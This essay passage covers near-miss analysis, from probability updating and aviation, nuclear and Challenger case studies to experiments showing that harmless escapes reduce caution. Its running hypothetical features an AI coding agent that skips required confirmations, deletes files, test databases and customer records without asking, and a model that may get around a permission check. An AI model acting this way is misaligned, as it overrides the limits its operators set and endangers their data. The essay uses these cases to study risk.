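Suppose the company expected the agent to skip the required confirmation for one mistaken command in ten, a Beta(1,9) guess, and knew from the log that the latest backup would be too old nine times in ten. Harm requires both a skipped confirmation and an old backup, so *q* starts at 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the agent asks for confirmation and an engineer says no, the estimated chance of a skip falls from 1/10 to 1/11, and *q* falls to 0.082. In March, the agent instead skipped the step, and a fresh backup happened to exist. That raises the estimate to 2/11 and *q* to 0.164.

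Nobody loses three weeks of orders in either version, but the second nearly doubles the estimated chance that the next mistake will do harm. The failed confirmation raises the estimate because it is new information about a barrier the company had trusted, and the lucky backup doesn't offset this because the company already knew the odds of finding one. When the barrier works, the estimate falls only slightly because the company expected it to work. It would take many more successes to lower the estimate much.

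American statistics on near midair collisions make a similar distinction. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics describes one class in which the aircraft, usually less than 100 feet apart, avoided a collision by chance rather than because a pilot acted. In another class, the aircraft were usually less than 500 feet apart and would probably have collided if neither pilot had acted. In a third, their direction and altitude made a collision improbable whatever the pilots did. A single total combines all three, although the second class provides some evidence that pilots can see and avoid each other and the first provides none.

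In many near-misses, one barrier fails and another holds. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how analysts of confidential pilot reports noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even though they were following at the prescribed distance. Their skill had kept them in control when the distance rule failed to protect them, but less skilled pilots would be relying on the same rule. The reports did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which took no corrective action until this kind of turbulence had contributed to several accidents.

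### Assumptions and how they fail

The arithmetic treats each run as an independent draw with the same odds. If ten copies of an agent misread the same badly worded instruction on the same afternoon, they would count as ten triggers even though they have a single cause. If one backup then saves all ten databases, the company has tested its backups only once, and counting ten harmless outcomes will make the estimate of *q* much too low.

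The odds also have to stay the same. A more capable model might misread instructions less often, which lowers *a*, but it might also find a way around a permission check that stopped its predecessor, which raises *q*. Wider access can raise the risk without any new incident. Suppose that after 100 runs and one harmless trigger, the company lets the agent manage the backups as well. The estimate of 0.33 for *q* dates from when the agent couldn't delete them. If every mistaken command now destroys both copies, *q* is 1 and the risk is 0.01, three times the figure in the table.

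The two factors may also affect each other. Srivastava and Sah assume that the chance of failure doesn't depend on how automated the system is, but they give two reasons it might. Companies may test highly automated systems more rigorously, which would make failures rarer. Such systems may also handle many more decisions and so encounter more unusual cases.

Complete records are the hardest condition to meet, because people notice harm but can easily overlook or hide a near-miss. If *q* is known to be 0.5 and three harmless triggers occurred in the 100 runs, the risk is 0.01. If staff recorded only one of the three, the company will calculate 0.005. Tamuz gives several reasons why such records have gaps. Air traffic controllers did not report a near-miss over La Guardia Airport because it didn't fit the technical definition of an operational error. The FAA also filed some similar events in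 separate databases, depending on whether it held the controller or the pilot accountable.

The number of near-miss reports also depends on what people expect to gain or lose by reporting. A pilot who reports a near-miss to the FAA's own collision database may face enforcement action based on that report, while one who sends it to the NASA-run Aviation Safety Reporting System may get limited immunity. Tamuz warns that the number of reports is not a reliable sign of whether flying has become safer. Automatic monitoring gives better counts, but voluntary reports often explain more about why something happened. A rise in AI near-miss reports would be just as ambiguous if developers had recently made reporting easier.

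### Learning from very few events

Where accidents are rare, near-misses may be most of the experience an organization has. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn from so little history. In one of its examples, a pilot narrowly avoids a collision. This is evidence both that the danger is real and that people can escape it, and the event alone doesn't show which lesson to stress. March and colleagues describe two broad strategies. An organization can study its few events in more detail and from more points of view, or it can imagine events that nearly happened and consider how they would have turned out.

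Both strategies help estimate *q*, though neither produces a number automatically. A hospital that examines one medication mix-up closely may find that a nurse caught it only because she knew the patient. Investigators can then simulate a near-event by asking what would have happened on her day off, which may reveal a weakness that years of counts of harmless outcomes would not. But they have to choose which alternatives are realistic, and two investigators can choose differently.

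Vicki Bier and Ali Mosleh brought the problem to risk analysts in a 1990 paper on accident precursors and near-misses. The National Academy of Engineering chapter *Defining and Analyzing Precursors* (2004) defines a precursor as an event that would have led to serious harm if a few conditions had been slightly different. It adds that probably every serious accident has had a precursor. That doesn't make precursors good predictors, because many are not followed by an accident.

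The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission runs a program that does this analysis systematically. According to Tamuz, it pools the reports that power plants must file after serious near-accidents, since any one plant has too few to study. Analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to estimate the chance that the remaining safety systems would also have failed, allowing damage to the reactor core. This is an estimate of *q* for that event. It doesn't depend on whether the core survived, so a near-miss with one weak barrier left gets a high figure. NASA developed its own version using the space shuttle. Maggio, Groen and colleagues, in *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, describe it as a bridge between risk models, which often rest on generic failure statistics, and the anomalies that engineers actually see.

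In *The performance of precursor-based estimators for rare event frequencies*, Bier and Yi (1995) used simulations to compare several ways of estimating accident rates from precursors. They note that precursor data can make estimates more accurate when accidents are sparse. But counting near-misses alone won't do this. If one run in 100 has a trigger and one trigger in 100 does harm, a company can expect about 100 triggers in 10,000 runs, which is plenty for estimating the trigger rate, *a*. It can expect only one harmful case, and it has a 37% chance of seeing none.

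People can estimate *q* better if they can break it into parts and test each separately. Suppose that harm requires both a confirmation check and a backup to fail, that each fails one time in ten, and that the two failures are independent. The check will then fail on about ten of the 100 triggers, which is enough for a rough estimate of its failure rate. Staff can test the backup by trying to restore from it, without waiting for the agent to delete something. They still need to verify that the failures are independent, because one power cut or stolen password could disable both safeguards.

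In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) proved that, without assumptions about how the probabilities are spread, no method can reliably estimate the total probability of outcomes that haven't yet appeared in a sample to within a given percentage of its true value. The small figures in the worked example also depend on prior assumptions. A company that had started with Beta(1,9) for *a*, expecting a trigger in one run out of ten, would put the risk after 100 quiet runs at 0.0045 instead of 0.0025.

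A single accident can mislead an analyst as easily as a record without accidents can. Srivastava and Sah illustrate their formula with Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes on August 1, 2012, after a faulty software deployment. They set this loss equal to the chance of failure × 0.9 × a maximum exposure of $500 million, and infer that the deployment had a 98% chance of failing. But $440 million was the cost of one failure, and the formula gives the average cost over many deployments, including those that go well. If losses had built up evenly and someone had stopped the system after a minute, the same arithmetic would have put the chance of failure at about 2% for the same careless deployment.

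### Nuclear false alarms

Scholars of nuclear weapons disagree about whether past false alarms and crises ended harmlessly because of good control or good luck. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and others developed the high-reliability view by studying aircraft carriers, air traffic control and similar organizations that run dangerous technology with few serious accidents. They credited these records to leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as machines, and constant training. Anyone who applies this view to nuclear forces will take a harmless false alarm mainly as evidence that *q* is low.

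The political scientist Scott Sagan opposed this view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near-accidents in the American nuclear forces. He drew on Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents will eventually happen in complex systems whose parts affect one another quickly. Sagan argued that backups can complicate a system and hide its faults, so a system may have serious weaknesses despite a long record without disaster.

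On November 9, 1979, data from a training scenario appeared on live screens at NORAD, the North American air defense command, and showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles, found nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. This looks like a barrier that worked, since the independent sensors existed for such checks. But the incident also showed that test data could reach live screens. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip produced another false attack. The two alarms are evidence for a higher *a* and for at least one effective barrier.

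On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a military base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, later found to be a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm also rang at other airfields, and at Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. Nobody had designed this as a safeguard, so the interceptors stayed on the ground partly by luck. That doesn't mean luck prevented a nuclear war, because the pilots would still have needed to find a target and decide to fire. Those steps would carry some weight under the Hong Kong investigators' test of counting the defenses that remained.

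In other cases, the outcome depended on one person. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system signaled that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm before he had any confirmation. If his superiors had chosen an experienced officer for that post so that he would use his judgment, he was a barrier. But the world was lucky that he was on duty that night if most of his colleagues would have passed the warning on as real, although people above him would still have had to decide what to do. One event can't show how the other officers would have behaved.

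*Too Close for Comfort*, a 2014 Chatham House report by Patricia Lewis, Benoît Pelopidas and colleagues, emphasized the role of luck in avoiding nuclear disaster. Drawing on declassified documents and interviews, it concluded that individuals had several times prevented disaster, often by disobeying protocol. Tertrais (2017), in *"On the brink"—really?*, reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and reached the opposite conclusion. He found that the people in charge had, with rare exceptions, been careful, and that even the closest incidents were not very close. Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, challenged such confidence in general, arguing that overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a source of danger.

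Part of the disagreement is about which events to count. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate over what counts as a nuclear near-miss and whether certain historical cases were close calls. Someone who counts every technical fault will find a high *a* and a low *q*, while someone who counts only events with a single barrier left will find fewer triggers and a higher *q*. The two could still agree on the risk of war.

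The 80 years without a nuclear war since 1945 are strong evidence against a constant annual risk as high as 5%, but only weak evidence for distinguishing a risk of 1% from one of 0.1%. The probability of going 80 years without a nuclear war is under 2% if the annual risk is 5%, about 45% if it is 1%, and about 92% if it is 0.1%. The difference between 1% and 0.1% is large for anybody deciding how much to spend on prevention.

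Counting more near-misses improves a risk estimate only to a limited extent. The online post *Catastrophes in high risk years become less likely* considers a hypothetical run of 20 high-risk years without a catastrophe. Such a run would be about 375,000 times as likely with a 5% yearly chance of catastrophe as with a 50% chance. The post concludes that the chance per near-miss was probably low, and that the events were less close to catastrophe than they seemed. This reasoning is sound for choosing between 5% and 50%, but the same 20 years are only 2.3 times as likely at 1% as at 5%. A low chance per crisis can also add up if crises are frequent.

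Another post, *What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, instead takes *q* from industry and applies it to global catastrophes. Its industrial estimates range from one accident per 50 to 100 near-misses to one per 3,000, partly because industries use different criteria. For ten nuclear near-misses, a ratio of one in 50 implies 0.2 expected disasters, and one in 3,000 implies about 0.003. Even if the figures were precise, a ratio from factories or transport probably would not hold for officers deciding whether to believe a missile warning.

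Past near-misses may also be a poor guide to the future because the people in charge change. McDermott (2026) argues in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* that many leaders of newer nuclear powers head personal regimes where institutions and public opinion constrain them less, so biases such as overconfidence affect their decisions more. If she is right, even a correct estimate of *q* for Washington and Moscow during the Cold War could be too low for these states.

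### Disasters that leave no observers

A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that survivors therefore underestimate such risks. In their example, a huge volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of occurring in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Among worlds where people survive, only one in 11 has had an eruption (0.05/0.55), so the true chance is 5.5 times the frequency that survivors find. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, objects that long survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare. This cancels the undercount, so the observed frequency is a reliable estimate if the record is long enough. He compares the survivor to a man who tosses a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads, while his dog has a known chance of barking at each head.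 Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence tells him nothing more about the coin. Thomas's argument assumes that people should reason about chances in the ordinary way even when the result affects how many people exist, and he expects others to dispute this. An earlier essay, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine. The *a* × *q* calculation supports both papers, because the number of triggers determines the estimate of *a*, and their harmless endings affect only the estimate of *q*.

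## How people read near-misses in experiments and in real storms

Whether a near-miss should reassure anyone depends on what they already knew about the triggers and the barriers. In most experiments by Georgetown University's Robin Dillon (who also publishes as Dillon-Merrill) and Catherine Tinsley, people who learned about a harmless near-miss took more risk afterwards than people who didn't.

### Rating a lucky manager

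*How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) begins with how people rate someone else's near-miss. Participants read about a project manager on an unmanned space mission. In the version retold in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, 2011), the manager, Chris, is short of time, so he doesn't investigate a possible design flaw and skips a peer review. In one outcome, the launch goes well and the spacecraft sends back its data. In another, the flaw causes a problem after launch, but the craft can still transmit because it happens to be favorably aligned with the sun. In the third, the alignment is unfavorable and the craft is lost.

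Students, NASA employees and NASA contractors gave the lucky manager about the same ratings as the successful one, and rated both significantly higher than the manager whose mission failed.

The gap in scores between the lucky manager and the failed one looks like outcome bias, because their cases differ only in the position of the sun. It is less clear that the lucky manager should have scored below the successful one. Both made the same choices with the same knowledge, so someone who rates only the decision can fairly give them the same mark. But the near-miss shows that the flaw was real, which can help a rater who was unsure how reckless it was to skip the checks. Dillon and Tinsley, who are mostly concerned with prevention, argue that when nobody holds a manager to account for a near-miss, both the manager and the organization lose a chance to learn.

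### Driving a rover at a known risk

In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of studies, students decided for themselves how much risk to take while operating a simulated Mars rover whose wheels could be damaged. They entered the rover's operations day by day and could look up estimates of wheel damage. The instructions described the payoffs. Everyone saw data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph of near-miss information. That group made riskier choices.

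An invented example shows how much the extra paragraph could reasonably change a reader's estimate of the danger. Suppose the instructions put the chance of wheel damage in a dust storm at 30%, and the paragraph describes three storms that did no damage. If the 30% comes from 100 earlier drives, three more harmless ones lower it to 30 in 103, or 29%. If it is a rough guess that deserves only as much weight as ten drives, they lower it to three in 13, or 23%. If the engineers had already counted those three storms in their figure, it stays at 30%.

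Even a small change in the estimated chance of damage can justify a different choice. If the loss from protecting the wheels is a quarter of the loss from damage, protection is worthwhile when the chance of damage is above 25%. A student who took the 30% as a rough guess could reasonably lower it below 25% and start driving through storms, but one who took it as well established could not. So the riskier choices alone don't prove that the students made an error, because that also depends on how much reason they had to trust the 30% figure.

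Dillon and Tinsley considered whether participants had revised the odds in this way, and concluded that the near-miss had lowered perceived risk without necessarily lowering the probability people would state. They speculated that the two come from different kinds of thinking, with felt danger based on associations and calculated probability based on rules. A student could therefore still say "30%" but find the storm less alarming.

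A questionnaire can't fully settle whether students believe a figure they have just read, because they can repeat it without believing it. A small bet would be a better test. If a student says the chance of damage is 30% but turns down a bet that pays four dollars for every dollar staked if the wheels break, the student may not believe the figure.

### Flood insurance and evacuation

In the first study in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011), people decided whether to buy flood insurance for a house. Those with information about a near-miss were less likely to buy it. According to a press release on Newswise, they chose less cover than the others, and some chose none.

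The same thing happened among members of the general public and people with a specific interest in risk and natural disasters. The press release calls the second group "professional risk experts", which may overstate their qualifications, but one would still expect them to know better. It also describes participants as having "experienced" a near-miss, though in these studies they read about one in a story.

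In the second study, on hurricane evacuation, Dillon and colleagues varied the stated probability of damage. The near-miss still had a strong effect. If people relied on it only because they didn't know the odds, stating the odds should have removed most of its influence, so ignorance of the odds is a poor explanation. Baron and Hershey took the same precaution of stating the odds in their medical and gambling cases.

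A reader who is told the probability might still learn something from a near-miss, by taking the probability as a figure for the whole district and the near-miss as evidence about one house. A house that stays dry while the rest of the street floods probably stands on higher ground. This objection is much weaker if the storm turned away before it arrived, because the house was never tested.

Clean records are also common where the danger is real. Suppose a town gets three separate warnings over the years, each with a 30% chance of damage to any given house. About 34% of houses will escape all three times (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the true chance were only 10%, about 73% would. A clean record is therefore about twice as likely at the lower figure, which gives a household some evidence for it, but very little compared with the hundreds of past storms forecasters can use to check their methods.

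### From "did not happen" to "almost happened"

Near-misses don't always make people less careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, compared resilient and vulnerable readings of near-misses in three settings: a household deciding whether to evacuate for a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. The participants varied in how much they knew about such hazards.

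Across settings, people responded to near-misses in similar ways. Those who saw a near-miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger of the next situation and made riskier decisions, such as going without protective measures. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and led people to protect themselves more.

Dillon and Tinsley (2015) produced the two readings in a later hurricane experiment, reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*. They told one group nothing about earlier events. A second group learned of a near-miss with no bad consequences, and a third learned of one that came with some conspicuous bad news. The second group was less likely to take protective measures than either of the others.

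In an invented example that works the same way, a homeowner is told, "Your house came through the last three hurricanes undamaged." This suggests that the house can withstand hurricanes. Adding "but in the last one the water stopped at your neighbor's doorstep" suggests that the house was lucky, even though it is undamaged in both versions.

But the second sentence also adds a fact. Water at the neighbor's doorstep is a good reason to think the next flood is more likely to get in. Dillon writes in *Close encounters* that a near-miss that highlights possible harm "adds information that counteracts" the reassuring effect. An experiment of this kind therefore changes both the evidence and how people interpret it, and some of the added caution may be reasonable. Testing the wording alone would require describing the same facts in two ways, for example by saying that the water "stopped short of"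 the house or that it "almost reached" it.

People outside a laboratory usually have to interpret a near-miss for themselves. Dillon, Tinsley and Burns (2014), in *Near-Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness*, therefore measured both what shapes this interpretation and how it affects perceived risk and later preparation. They consider the interpretation critical to what people do next.

Daniel Kahneman and Carol Varey had earlier examined what people mean by "almost". *Propensities and Counterfactuals* (1990) discusses close counterfactuals, which are alternatives to reality that almost happened. It distinguishes two ways of judging how likely a result was. People judge dispositions from what they could know before the episode began, such as a racehorse's record, and propensities from cues during the episode, such as the horse gaining on the leader over the last few meters. Kahneman and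 Varey argue that people say "almost" only when they see a strong propensity toward the result that didn't occur. People would say that an outsider almost won if it lost by a nose after a late charge, but they wouldn't say this of a favorite that finished far back in sixth, however good its chances were that morning.

The same distinction applies to storms. Suppose two hurricanes each have a 30% chance of hitting a town three days ahead. One fades far out at sea, while the other heads straight for the coast and turns away on the last evening. Neither causes a disaster, but the second almost does. A resident who hears only that the house is undamaged has no cue that disaster was close and can easily stop at "it did not happen". Recognizing that "it almost happened" requires some knowledge of how the danger developed, which is probably why the vulnerable versions of these stories need an extra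 detail.

Closeness can also mislead people. A lottery player whose ticket is one digit off has no better chance next week than anyone else. If forecasters could tell a day ahead that a band of high pressure would push the second hurricane out to sea, its last-minute turn was a less narrow escape than it seemed to people on shore. A vulnerable reading is accurate only if whatever prevented the disaster could easily have failed.

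Gambling researchers use "near-miss" differently, to mean a loss that looks close to a win and can make people want to keep playing. The conference paper *Missed It By 'That Much'* (2026) extends that idea to companies that fall just short of a performance target, and argues that their frustrated managers take disproportionate risks.

### What a harmless ending changes

Dillon thinks that near-misses mainly affect how people see the danger or consequences of an event, and don't change how likely they think it is. Whether this is an error depends on what happened. If an earlier hurricane of the same strength struck and broke only a few roof tiles, a homeowner has a reason to expect less damage next time, but if it never arrived, the homeowner has learned nothing about how the roof will hold.

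Optimism may also be involved. In the 2015 experiment, Dillon and Tinsley measured participants' general optimism and their inclination to take risks. The inclination to take risks was stable across the groups, but people felt more optimistic after a near-miss that left no obvious sign of damage. This optimism statistically helped account for the link between the near-miss and weaker protective choices. However, the researchers didn't vary optimism independently of the near-miss, so something else, such as relief, could have caused both the optimism and the choices.

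Kirshner (2021), in *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near-miss events*, offers an explanation that does involve likelihood. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how often something happens in general and too much to the details of the case at hand. According to construal level theory, people do this more when they think about a situation concretely rather than abstractly. Kirshner investigated this in four studies. On his account, a householder misjudges the odds by relying on three remembered storms instead of the long record behind the forecast.

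These explanations predict different behavior. If Dillon is right, a householder who has had a lucky escape could accept the forecast of a 30% chance of damage, bet in line with it and still feel safe enough to stay at home. If base-rate neglect is the cause, the householder would also bet as though the chance were lower. One explanation could be true of some people and the other of others, or each could be true of the same person at different times.

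People seem to differ in how they read near-misses. *Take a risk or proceed with caution* (2020) compared people in three studies by how much they focus on preventing bad results. Those with a strong focus on prevention saw greater risk in a near-loss, the paper's term for a narrowly avoided loss. An average effect across a sample can therefore hide people who respond in the opposite way.

### Failed bombs and lost data

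*Individuals' Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*, by Dillon-Merrill, Tinsley and Shiffman, studied reactions to terrorism, a danger that most people know only from the news. Participants largely discounted a near-miss attack and how it could have caused casualties if not for luck.

Ignoring an event is different from finding it reassuring, but it can also be a mistake. A bomb that fails to explode in a crowded station because of a bad detonator is still evidence that somebody was willing and able to put it there, and the next bomb-maker can use a better detonator.

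In the same project, people who read only news of an attack were more likely to postpone going to a public event in the next couple of days than people who also read a message meant to prepare them for such risks. The news-only group was also less confident in its ability to cope. Whether postponing was excessive depends on the event and the chance of a second attack, so less caution is not necessarily worse judgment here.

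Heather Rosoff, Jinshu Cui and Richard John found a less discouraging pattern in *Heuristics and Biases in Cyber Security Dilemmas* (2013). In one experiment, participants imagined having had a false alarm, a near-miss or a real loss of data, and then chose between a safe and a risky way of using a computer. They chose the safe option more often after a near-miss than after a false alarm, and most often after a loss. A sensible learner who knew little about the danger would respond in roughly the same way.

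The result doesn't directly contradict the hurricane experiments, because Dillon and Tinsley mostly compared people told about a near-miss with people given no information, while Rosoff and colleagues compared a near-miss with a false alarm. People could find a near-miss more alarming than a false alarm and still feel safer than people given no information. Imagining a computer about to lose its data may also give people the cues that make a disaster seem to have almost happened.

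### Hurricane Dorian and other real storms

An American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA) article for safety professionals calls the research "unequivocal" in showing that people are much more likely to find near-misses reassuring than alarming. Studies of real storms have had less consistent results.

In late August 2019, forecasters expected Hurricane Dorian to hit the middle of Florida's east coast. It strengthened to Category 5, the highest on the scale, but never made landfall in the state. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, De Wolf, Robinson and colleagues report on telephone interviews with 871 residents of flood-prone areas between August 29 and September 2, while the storm still threatened them. Several months later, 255 of the same households answered a second survey.

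| Measure | Change after Dorian missed |
|---|---|
| Worry about flooding at home | Fell from 2.6 to 2.4 (*p* = 0.017) |
| Concern about the consequences of a flood | No significant change |
| Stated yearly probability of a flood | No significant change |
| Expected cost of repairs | No significant change |
| Aversion to risk in general | Fell from 3.9 to 2.8 (*p* < 0.001) |

The *p*-value of 0.017 means that if worry hadn't really changed, fewer than 2% of such surveys would show a difference at least this large. Because the survey had four measures of perceived flood risk, a strict correction for repeated testing would require a value below 0.0125, which this result misses. De Wolf and colleagues had predicted the fall in worry, which makes it more credible, but they had also predicted a fall in concern, which the data didn't clearly show.

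The survey seems at first to support Dillon and Tinsley's claim about feelings and stated probabilities, because worry fell while the stated probability held steady. Similarly, as the storm approached, worry and concern were higher in periods of stronger wind, but estimates of the yearly flood probability were not.

Even a careful resident might have answered the same way. The probability question concerned an ordinary year, and a single storm barely changes the chance of a flood in such a year. Residents also had good reason to worry less months later, because the danger was greater in the days before a possible landfall. The probability scale was also coarse. One category covered everything between one flood in 10 years and one in 100, so a resident's estimate could rise from 1 in 90 to 1 in 20 without changing the answer.

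There was no survey from before the threat, so nobody can tell whether worry dropped below its usual level, as the near-miss effect predicts, or just went back to normal. A comparison group of Floridians outside the danger zone would also have helped. The second survey mixed telephone interviews with online questionnaires, which may have changed some answers. The sample was older and better educated than the coastal population, and only 12% of the people contacted for the first survey had responded.

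Risk aversion changed by 1.1 points on an 11-point scale, much more than worry did, but in the 2015 laboratory experiment the inclination to take risks had been stable. De Wolf and colleagues think people become more cautious in an emergency and less cautious once it is over. Reading a story about a hurricane probably can't produce that caution, which is one reason to be careful about applying the laboratory results to people with a real storm offshore.

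Residents whose homes had flooded before were more likely than others to feel less worried and less concerned after Hurricane Dorian. They had also been more worried than others during the threat, so their worry had more room to decrease, and the decrease doesn't necessarily mean they had learned to underestimate the danger.

In the first survey, people whose homes had flooded had about five times the odds of giving a higher yearly flood probability, after adjustment for other factors. Living in an official flood zone made no detectable difference to the estimates. Residents thus seem to have relied more on what had happened to their own homes than on the official maps, a habit that would make an undamaged house reassuring.

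The survey compared feelings and estimates, and didn't test whether people prepared less for the next hurricane. Dillon recounts an older study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) that comes closer to that question. In 1996, some South Carolinians evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, and Hurricane Fran threatened soon afterwards. Dow and Cutter looked for a "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore a warning because the last one came to nothing. They found no evidence of one, and the needless evacuations played only a minor role in people's decisions about Fran.

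This null result deserves weight because it concerns real behavior, but it is not a clean test of the resilient reading. A family that evacuates for Bertha and comes home to an undamaged house mainly learns how reliable warnings are. The stories in the experiments are closer to the experience of a family that stays and is unharmed, because that family has seen its own risky choice turn out well.

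In *Optimism Following a Tornado Disaster*, Jerry Suls and colleagues (2013) studied a disaster that did strike. Six months after the tornado, residents of the damaged neighborhoods rated their own risk lower than residents of undamaged ones did, so visible damage nearby doesn't always make people feel more vulnerable. The difference later disappeared. People may have felt safer for a time because they had survived, or because they believed a tornado wouldn't hit the same place twice.

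Other surveys suggest the opposite. According to the Association of American Universities, Gabrielle Wong-Parodi and Dana Rose Garfin found in 2020 that people in Florida and Texas who had been through major hurricanes tended to see more risk in the coming season and to say they were taking precautions. Jordan (2022) describes later surveys in those two states and California, in which bad experiences were among the main factors that led people to take or accept protective measures such as flood insurance and planned power cuts. These findings fit the idea that harm makes people feel vulnerable, but they concern people who were hit, so they provide little evidence about people who were narrowly missed.

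### When lower concern is a mistake

Under the probability model, relief after a near-miss is reasonable when the harmless outcome reveals something that will still be true next time. The table applies this test to the main settings of the experiments. Its examples are illustrations and do not come from the experimenters' scripts.

| Setting | Lower concern is reasonable if | Lower concern is a mistake if |
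|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | The damage estimate was a rough guess and leaves out the earlier drives | The estimate comes from a long record that already includes them |
| Flood insurance | The street flooded and the house stayed dry because it stands higher | The storm turned away before it reached the street |
| Evacuation | Equally strong storms struck and the house held | The storms missed, and forecasters have given reliable odds for the next one |
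| Cruise | The crew saw the storm in time and could steer around it | No storm happened to cross the route |
| Oil drilling | A safety device stopped the trouble as designed | The trouble happened to start in calm weather with help nearby |
| Terrorist attack | Guards found the bomb in a routine search | The detonator failed |

Dillon and her colleagues define a near-miss as an event in which chance prevented the disaster, so their studies are mostly about the circumstances in the last column. The evidence that people responded wrongly is strongest in the evacuation study, because the researchers stated the probability of damage and people still reacted to the near-miss. It is next strongest in the rover study, where the students could look up the estimates. In the insurance study, whether the response was an error depends more on what participants could reasonably infer about the house from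 its history.

Several of the experiments compared people who were given a history of earlier hurricanes with people who were given none. Someone with no information about earlier hurricanes might imagine almost anything, including a bad one. A stricter comparison would tell the group without a history that they had lived in the house for just as long and no storm had come near. By the *a* × *q* calculation, the near-miss group should then usually be more worried, unless everyone already knew how often storms come. If the near-miss group were still calmer, the evidence that they were making an error would be much stronger.

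Whether a near-miss makes people's estimates of danger more or less accurate also depends on what they believed beforehand. In the Dorian survey, 26% of residents overestimated the yearly probability of a flood at home compared with the official maps, and 14% underestimated it. The people Suls and colleagues questioned put their chance of injury from a future tornado at around 10%, while storm experts calculated about 1%. A lucky escape could lead someone with such a high estimate to lower it, bringing it closer to the truth, even though the escape was no evidence for the change. The same response would leave someone who had already underestimated the danger even less prepared.

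## How repeated escapes make a warning sign seem normal

The experiments on near-misses mostly tested how individuals respond to a single story or storm. In an organization, the same fault can recur for years, and the people who first accept it set the standard for those who judge it next. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015; first published 1996), which traces the decisions that led to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

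### How the standard moves

Suppose the company's rules require the coding agent to ask before it deletes anything, and it deletes a temporary file without asking. The engineers find that nobody needed the file and decide to accept unconfirmed deletions of temporary files. A month later the agent deletes a test database without asking. This breaks the rule just as the first deletion did, but the engineers now compare it with the last deletion they accepted, and it seems only slightly worse. Nobody has lost anything, so they accept it too. When the agent then deletes a former customer's records, that again seems only slightly worse than deleting test data. The engineers would have refused if someone had proposed on the first day that the agent could delete customer records without asking.

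When people take a near-miss as a sign of resilience, they worry less about that event. When escapes repeat, they also judge each new event against the ones they have already accepted, so small errors add up. Newcomers can notice the gap between the rule and the practice more easily than people who sat through every review. Vaughan told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules* that insiders can come to see as normal what outsiders see as plainly deviant.

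### The O-rings before Challenger

Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the space shuttle. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary, sealed each joint between segments. Putty was supposed to shield the rings from hot gas. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), neither NASA nor Thiokol expected the gas to touch the rings at all.

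In a 1977 pressure test, the joint opened slightly under load, although Thiokol had calculated that it would close. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol's engineers didn't expect significant problems, and the basic design stayed the same. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the secondary ring might not seal once pressure had built up, and they reclassified the joint as a part whose failure could by itself destroy the shuttle. NASA then waived its rule requiring a backup, but managers at both NASA and Thiokol continued to treat the secondary ring as a backup.

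The table follows the damage that inspectors found when they took the boosters apart after flights.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches (1.3 mm) into a primary ring | Nobody reported it at the top-level review for the next flight |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Gas eroded primary rings in two joints | NASA accepted further erosion, because Thiokol calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches and a test ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing |
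| 51-C, January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings and, for the first time, heated a secondary ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the secondary ring lost 0.032 inches | Marshall put a constraint on later launches, then waived it for each one |

At first, no gas was supposed to reach the rings. By 1984 NASA accepted erosion of a primary ring up to a calculated limit, and by early 1985 it accepted gas getting past one as long as the secondary ring held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the July 1985 constraint required his team to present data before each flight on whether the latest damage was within their "experience base". That base grew with every flight that came back with new damage.

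*System Effects*, Vaughan's later chapter on both shuttle accidents, describes three ways the evidence misled engineers. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with less or none, as in late 1984. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. For example, Thiokol said 51-C's damage was partly due to the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Eventually the signals became routine. In 1985, eight of the nine flights came back with signs of hot gas at the seals.

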